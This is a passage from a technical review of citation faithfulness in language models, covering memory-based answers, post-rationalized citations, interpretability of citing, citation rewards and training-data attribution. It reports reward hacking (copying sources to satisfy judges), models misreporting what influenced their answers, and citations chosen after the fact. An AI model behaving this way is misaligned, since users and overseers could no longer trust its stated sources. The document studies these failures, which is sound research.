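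Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory automatically, but a standard entailment checker did no better than chance. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for support finds nothing wrong. The argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result, because the experimenters had removed the claimed number from every passage. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 35 answers from memory, and the cited passage never contained the number. The checker overlooked plain contradictions and rated these answers as better supported, on average, than the ones from the passages.

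The best detector tested compares the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. It works better than chance on every model, but it mostly measures whether the model could produce the number unaided. Of 220 numbers that the 7-billion-parameter model could produce unaided, the model dropped 191 when the edited passage gave a different number. Flagging every fact that a model can produce unaided would therefore flag many faithful citations.

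### How Llama decides to add a citation

The other approach is to examine the network while it cites. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether a citation follows an answer.

In one experiment, the model answered each question twice, once with a document that contains the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same structure. The prompt included an instruction to cite the document only if the model used it. After writing "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model can continue with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop. The difference between the model's scores for these two tokens, $D$, measures how strongly it favors citing.

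They then used *activation patching*, which swaps internal vectors between runs, as Farahani and Johansson did with Atlas. The score is the share of the difference in $D$ that returns when one vector from the relevant run is copied into the unrelated one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Copying in the opposite direction shows which vectors the citation can't do without.

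The results suggest the following sequence:

1. In the network's earliest layer, an MLP adds information to the vector for "Uganda" in the document.
2. The signal moves to "Uganda" in the question. The question's wording is identical in both runs, yet replacing the vector at this word is enough to restore or destroy the citation. The vector apparently marks the name as one that also occurs in the document.
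3. Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 process this signal. Corrupting one of them, head 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the inclination to cite. Restoring a single component usually brought back only 10% to 30%, as if several conditions had to hold at once.
4. Later components, including the MLP in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket above that of the full stop.

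Van Dort and Heuss reasoned that if citing a document depended on having used it, the model's internal representation of the answer should be among the strongest influences on the citation. They found that it wasn't, and conclude that the model cites largely by matching names, which can happen in parallel with answering.

The evidence for name matching is good, but the experiment couldn't have found much else. Patching reveals only what differs between the two runs, and the unrelated documents stated the same kind of fact about a different subject. If the model also checks whether the document gives a capital, both documents would pass and patching wouldn't reveal the check. A document about Uganda's rivers would test this. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produces its answer, so they can't say how far that process overlaps with the one they studied. They tested one model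 with a single document in its input.

Name matching doesn't fully explain the Ledger case either. The cartoon passage was already about Batman and the Joker, the names in the question, but Qwen cited it only once it also contained words from the answer. Qwen must also have been using some match with the answer.

Van Dort and Heuss then scaled the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of those that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying the outputs of others by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. Across the full question set, however, strengthening the components also produced a few more citations of irrelevant documents. The components seem to control how readily the model cites in general, so adjusting them can increase the number of citations without making them more faithful. On HotpotQA, where the model had to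 cite exactly the right set of documents, amplification raised the number of fully correct responses from 4 to 124, out of 6,808.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained small classifiers to detect whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's own knowledge, regardless of citations. The classifiers used the hidden states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each training example involved a name that was either in the passage but unknown to the model, or known to the model but missing from the passage, so only one source was available. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96, while classifiers that saw only the text reached about 0.67.

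Brink and colleagues found a much clearer signal than Abbas and colleagues did in output probabilities, but on an easier problem. Post-rationalization happens when the passage and the weights both contain the answer, and Brink and colleagues left such cases out of their training data. Their classifier also did well on an outside test in which passage and memory conflict. It is harder to establish whether the classifier can identify the source when the two agree, because the answer is the same either way.

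A model can show signs of using memory and still cite correctly. *FACTUM* (2026), which looks for wrong citations in long reports, found that strong activity in the feed-forward layers, the main route for stored knowledge, correlated with correct citations.

### Larger and deployed models

The direct evidence on citation faithfulness comes mostly from small models. The 2026 planting test used models with 7 billion parameters, the internal analysis of citing used one with 8 billion, and Abbas and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion. The experiment on Command R+, a larger model, dates from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a planting or alteration test of how a current frontier model cites retrieved passages.

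Abbas and colleagues say they couldn't include closed frontier models because these don't reveal the probabilities their detector needs. The alteration test can still be run on closed models, since it needs only the model's answers. Researchers have given GPT-5.5 and other closed models documents with false facts, though without asking for citations.

Studies of deployed systems mostly test whether sources support answers. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) does this for ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checks individual claims against cited and retrieved pages. It also found that ChatGPT cited only 13.3% of the search results it received. The other results could have influenced an answer without being cited, and checking the citations wouldn't reveal this.

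Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed commercial questions over 90 days. When they replayed the questions through ChatGPT's API, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano, every page the model cited came from its own search results. But 46% of the brands it mentioned had no supporting page, so many of those names probably came from its weights. The study doesn't show which of the cited pages affected the answers.

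The closest thing to a faithfulness test on frontier models concerns hints from users. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questions with a suggested answer and told them to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if a model gave the suggested answer when it was included but at most once when it was removed.

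Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged a user's suggestion in 10% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and GPT-6.1-sol did so in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. So these models often misreport what their answers depend on. These rates may not hold for retrieved passages, because a model may cite a document more readily than it acknowledges a user's influence.

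Zhou and colleagues tested passages only on small open models, which typically made the opposite error. Before special training, Qwen3-8B tended to credit passages even when it would have given the same answer without them. Training on the results of removal tests reduced this error.

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested how a page's format affects the citations of a larger model, a search agent built on GPT-5.4. They froze its search transcripts and picked 113 pairs of pages in which both pages supported the same fact. They then rewrote one page of each pair, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and had the model write its final answer again. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, while the other page's citations hardly changed. A page's format can therefore affect how often GPT-5.4 cites it, even when the facts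 stay the same. Selvam and Ghosh point out that this measures which pages the model visibly credits, not which pages it relies on.

They also regenerated some answers from identical transcripts, and 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. Khan and Bhuyan could assume a control rate of zero because their model always gives the same answer to the same input. With GPT-5.4, some citations would move to the planted passage by chance, so an experimenter would have to run the control for every kind of passage and repeat each run several times.

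## Training for citation: rewards for cited passages and links to training documents

Unlike the search agents in the planting test, some models have been rewarded for their citations. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were the first language models trained on human preferences to quote evidence for their answers. WebGPT searched the web and collected quotations as it read, and GopherCite quoted web pages verbatim to support its answers. In both projects, people compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer. The raters could check whether a quotation supported an answer, but not whether the model had relied on it. Most later citation rewards also measure only support, although a language model now judges it instead of people.

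### A formula for support

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent to write long reports with citations and rewarded it for citing well. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted that reward for a similar agent. Both agents started from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

The reward treats a report as a list of claims. A judge, which is another language model, helps to give each claim two scores:

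- *Recall* is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it doesn't support it. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none (a transition, for example) and 0 if it states a fact that needs a source.
- *Precision* is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The harmonic mean of the two is the claim's F1, and the average over all claims, $\bar{F}_1$, makes up 60% of the reward:

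$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}}$$

In DR Tulu, $R_{\text{format}}$ is the share of citations that point to a passage the agent really retrieved. Here is an invented report with four claims:

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1874. | gives the date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It has granite walls, is 31 metres tall and is still in use. | gives the walls and height only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
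| A storm put out its lamp in 1903. | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Its later history was quieter, as the next section explains. | none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.67. If both citations point to retrieved passages, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.80. A report in which every claim cites a retrieved but irrelevant passage would still receive a reward of 0.4.

DeepRubric uses a more elaborate format score, which ignores very short cited phrases and gives a slightly higher reward if the citations are spread across the report and refer to at least six different passages. The whole citation reward is a fifth of the agent's total reward. Half of the total comes from a *rubric*, a list of facts and comparisons that a good report on the question should contain.

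Both agents improved greatly on the citation scores of SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature:

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric after imitation | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric after reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 72.2 |
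| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |

DeepRubric gained most of its precision from imitating GPT-5.1 on only 200 questions. Reinforcement learning then added 7.6 points of precision and 10.8 points of recall, but both the rubric and the citation reward could have contributed to these gains.

When a judge compares a claim with its source, a model can also satisfy it easily by copying the source, since a passage fully supports a copy of itself. Shao and colleagues cite verbatim copying as an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designers wanted. To counter reward hacking, they have a language model compare the agent's reports during training and add criteria to the rubric, including penalties for faults it finds.

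### Switching off DR Tulu's citation reward

To see whether the citation reward mattered, Shao and colleagues split one training run in two at step 650. One branch kept the reward and the other dropped it, and both continued to step 1,300:

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 (scientific literature) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
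| DeepResearchBench (general reports) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The paper concludes that the rubric accounts for most of the agent's improvement. That is reasonable for overall report quality, but the difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that dropping the reward helped, since changing only the tool that reads web pages moved the finished agent's average by 0.5.

The ablation provides much less evidence about citations because it reports each benchmark's overall score, without separate figures for citation precision and recall. Only the SQAv2 score directly includes these two measures, as two of four equally weighted parts. The other two parts measure how much of the rubric the report covers and how relevant its content is, so better coverage could offset worse citations in the overall score.

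Something like this seems to have happened later in DR Tulu's training. The team's main run also used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps, and Zhu and colleagues list SQAv2 scores for two later checkpoints:

| DR Tulu checkpoint | Rubric coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 84.8 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Step 1,900 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |

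Citation quality fell by at least two points while the overall score stayed the same. No matching run kept the citation reward, so removing it may not have caused the drop, but citation quality clearly didn't collapse without it. Both branches of the ablation had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the experiment tests whether an agent needs to keep receiving it and can't show whether the agent needed it to learn to cite.

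### Rewarding a chain of evidence

Search agents that answer short questions can reach the right answer by checking only one of several conditions in the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, give such agents extra reward for citing evidence for each step. A language model first breaks the question into single facts.

Take the invented question "Which mayor opened a granite lighthouse in a harbour town and later wrote a book about it?" It contains four facts, with blanks for the names that the agent has to find:

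1. [Town] has a granite lighthouse.
2. [Mayor] was mayor of [town] when the lighthouse opened.
3. [Mayor] wrote [book].
4. [Book] is about the lighthouse in [town].

A fact counts only if the final response names everything in it, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the answer through other supported facts. If the agent names the right mayor and town, with good sources for facts 1 and 2, but never names the book, it gets credit for two of the four facts. If its sources didn't support fact 2, it would also lose credit for fact 1, because nothing would link the town to the mayor.

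The reward combines this share with the correctness of the answer:

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{answer}}\,\hat{R}_{\text{facts}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\hat{R}_{\text{facts}}$ is the share of facts the agent covered divided by the best share among its attempts at the same question. If another attempt covered all four facts, the agent in the example gets a reward of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The reward for a wrong answer is 0, however well the agent cites its sources.

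Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with and without the extra reward. They then compared responses to questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search problems, using only questions that all the agents had solved. On average, each question contained 10.1 facts:

| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts supported and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
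| Reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Reward for answers and cited facts | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the agent support fewer of the facts than before. The extra reward reversed this and also improved accuracy. When the agents could use twice as much text as in reinforcement learning, they solved 20.5% of BrowseComp after imitation, 18.9% with the reward for correct answers alone and 24.8% with both rewards.

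The third check was necessary. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter agent learned to collect names that each matched a single fact but were unrelated to its answer, and its BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

However, the judge checks each fact against all the cited pages together, so an agent can attach the right page to the wrong sentence without losing any reward. The planting test measures this kind of error. As with Self-RAG's support token, an agent that can already answer without searching still earns the full reward if it finds a page that agrees with its answer.

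Another reward depends on whether the model picks the same source as a human author. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed citations from passages in scientific papers and trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to search for the cited papers. The agent earned 1 for finding the cited paper and 0 for any other, even one that supported the passage equally well. Training on 350 passages raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8%. Choi and colleagues treat this as a step towards faithful attribution, but the agent finds sources for statements it didn't write, so its score can't show whether a model relied on what it cites.

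### SelfCite: a reward based on removal

SelfCite builds a removal test into the reward. Chuang and colleagues give a model a long text divided into numbered sentences, and the model cites sentence numbers after each statement it writes. Let $C$ be the full text, $E$ the cited sentences and $r$ the statement. The reward adds the two scores described at the start of this reference, one for removing the cited sentences and one for keeping only them:

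$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{necessity}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose the statement "The lighthouse opened in 1874" has a probability of 0.60 given the full text. Sentence A gives the date, and sentence B mentions the lighthouse without a date. With invented probabilities, three possible citations score as follows:

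| Citation | Probability without the cited text | Probability with only the cited text | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.48 | −0.18 | 2.30 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −2.71 | −2.66 |
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.55 | 2.71 | −0.09 | 2.62 |

Citing A scores far better than citing B. Citing both scores best, even though B adds almost nothing, so the reward favours long citations. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject citations of more than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence.

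The reward has two uses. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes a statement once, proposes ten citations for it and keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward also supplies training data, which consists of pairs of answers with identical statements, one with the original citations and the other with the best ones. To keep the model from simply learning to cite more, the original citations are padded with random nearby sentences when they are shorter than the best ones.

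The starting model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B already fine-tuned to cite. Its average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, was 73.8. Best-of-N sampling raised this to 77.5, training to 77.9, and the two together to 79.1. The average citation also grew from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens after training, which may explain some of the gain.

SelfCite's reward comes closer to measuring reliance than an entailment check does, because it depends on the model that wrote the statement. An entailment check only compares two texts, so its result is the same whichever model wrote the statement. If a model has memorized the date, the probability of the statement might be 0.90 without sentence A and 0.94 with A alone. SelfCite's reward for citing A would then be only 0.04, while the entailment score would still be the maximum.

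The reward can still fail in several ways:

- **Two sentences give the same date.** Citing either alone gets a low score, because the other can still supply the date.
- **An earlier sentence of the answer already gives the date.** The earlier part of the answer stays in the input during the test, so the model can copy the date from there after the cited text is gone.
- **The cited text influences the statement without supporting it.** A sentence about a hotel that opened in 1874 could raise the probability of that year. An entailment check would catch this, so the two kinds of check work better together.
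- **The statement came from the weights.** SelfCite changes the citation and leaves the statement alone. If no sentence in the text affected the statement, choosing the best-scoring one still produces a post-rationalized citation. A minimum reward for showing a citation would help here.

In LongBench-Cite, GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports each statement. The results therefore show that a reward based on removal improves citation correctness, but not how often these failures occur. Measuring the reward's effect on faithfulness would require an alteration test before and after training.

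### VERITAS: rewarding the reasoning between searches

A search agent's reasoning can ignore the passages it has just retrieved. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, divide an agent's work into three transitions and check each one:

- *Think-search*: does the query follow from the reasoning before it?
- *Information-think*: does the reasoning after a search make proper use of the results?
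- *Think-answer*: does the final reasoning support the answer?

Search-R1 scored 93.5% on the first transition on Natural Questions, but its information-think score was only 68.5% there and 56.4% on HotpotQA. VERITAS, the team's training method, therefore adds a reward for information-think faithfulness, weighted at 0.05 against 1 for a correct answer. The team also tried rewarding the third transition, but that was less effective.

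A language model with 14 billion parameters gives the reward. It learned to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements and agreed with a human on 91 of 100 test cases. These are averages over seven question sets:

| Training | Exact match | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Search-R1 with a reward for correct format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| VERITAS | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
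| VERITAS, extra reward from the first step | 43.3 | 76.6 | not given |

The second row shows that a simple reward can make an agent's reasoning worse without lowering its accuracy. That agent often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had found, and kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

VERITAS normally trains for correct answers alone during the first pass through the data, then phases in the extra reward. In the last row, the team applied the extra reward from the start, and the faithfulness score rose further but accuracy fell. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. It could also be an ordinary trade-off, since accuracy can fall even if the model really does become more faithful.

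The information-think scores warrant some caution because the model that gave the rewards in training also graded the results. The think-answer score is more independent. It measures whether the answer's words appear in the agent's final reasoning, and it rose by 6.1 points even though training had no separate reward for it.

"Faithful" has a weaker meaning here than in citation faithfulness. The judge checks only whether the reasoning is consistent with the passages, so an agent that answers from memory can still pass every time. VERITAS does make the reasoning easier to follow by showing which result supposedly led to which step.

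### Teaching a model to name its training documents

All these rewards apply to passages in the model's input. When an answer comes from the model's weights, its true source is whatever training text taught the model the fact. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to name that text.

The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 short documents about invented people. A document might state where Lora Johnston works and where Kyle Goodwin studied. Each document has an identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appears in only one document, so it has a single correct source.

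The model first trains on the documents with their identifiers inserted. It then learns to answer questions about half of the documents and add the identifier of the source to each answer. The test uses questions about the other half, for which the model has never been trained to give a source.

The position of the identifier strongly affected whether the model could cite the right document. When the identifier appeared only at the end of a document, the model learned to predict it from the whole text and couldn't produce it from a single fact. Putting it at the beginning didn't work either, and made the answers worse. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those.

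Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia articles more than any other design. A design that adds less text keeps one identifier at the end of the document and teaches the model to follow its answer by reciting the rest of the document until it reaches the identifier. This also gave reasonable results and raised perplexity less, but each answer takes longer to generate.

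Identifiers that contain part of a surname make the task easier, since a question about Lora Johnston already suggests one with "joh" in it. When Khalifa and colleagues used random eight-digit numbers instead, the model still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers, so it had learned to link facts to documents. It learned this only after training on several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating single facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

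On this data, a model that names the right document also identifies where it learned the fact, because it couldn't have learned it anywhere else. But real training data may contain thousands of pages that give Napoleon's birth date, and a model that names one of them has given a correct source without showing that it learned the date from that page. It might also recall the fact and the document's identifier separately.

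The experiment is also small and covers only simple facts. The 2025 OLMoTrace paper reviewed it and noted that nobody had extended this kind of method to a training set of trillions of tokens.

### OLMoTrace: searching the training data

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's training data after the model has answered, and leaves its training unchanged. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

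It takes five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 by how well they match the whole conversation.

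The first step is fast because the team sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the system finds where the response from that word onwards would fall in this ordering. The longest match is in one of the entries next to that point. An average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

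The system measures how distinctive a stretch of text is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A lower product means a more distinctive stretch. Four common tokens with frequencies of 0.02 give 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, while three rare tokens with frequencies of 0.0001 give 10⁻¹². The system would therefore prioritize keeping the second stretch, even though it is shorter.

GPT-4o rated the relevance of the documents OLMoTrace retrieved on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document scored 1.82 on average, and the top five averaged 1.50. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. In another, a calculation in OLMo's solution to a competition problem appeared verbatim in its post-training data.

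Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat matching training documents as causes of the response, or as evidence for it. A match shows that the model had the chance to learn the words from that document. The model could also have learned them from another document that contains them, and the user sees at most ten such documents. Or it could have put the words together itself, since many ordinary phrases appear somewhere in 4.6 trillion tokens of training data.

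A search for exact words can match a document that contradicts the model's claim. "It is a myth that the lighthouse opened in 1874" contains the claim word for word. The search can also miss a page that says "the light was first lit in 1874", even though the model may have learned the date from it. So unlike RETRO's log of neighbours, the search can't rule out a document as a source.

An experimenter would have to train the model again without a training document to show that the document caused an answer. This removal test on the training data would take far too much compute to run for each answer at this scale. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for trillions of tokens. Even a perfect removal test would often find no effect, because the model would still learn the same fact from the remaining pages. The source links in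 a limited memory model's datastore avoid this difficulty, but only for facts that the model looks up.
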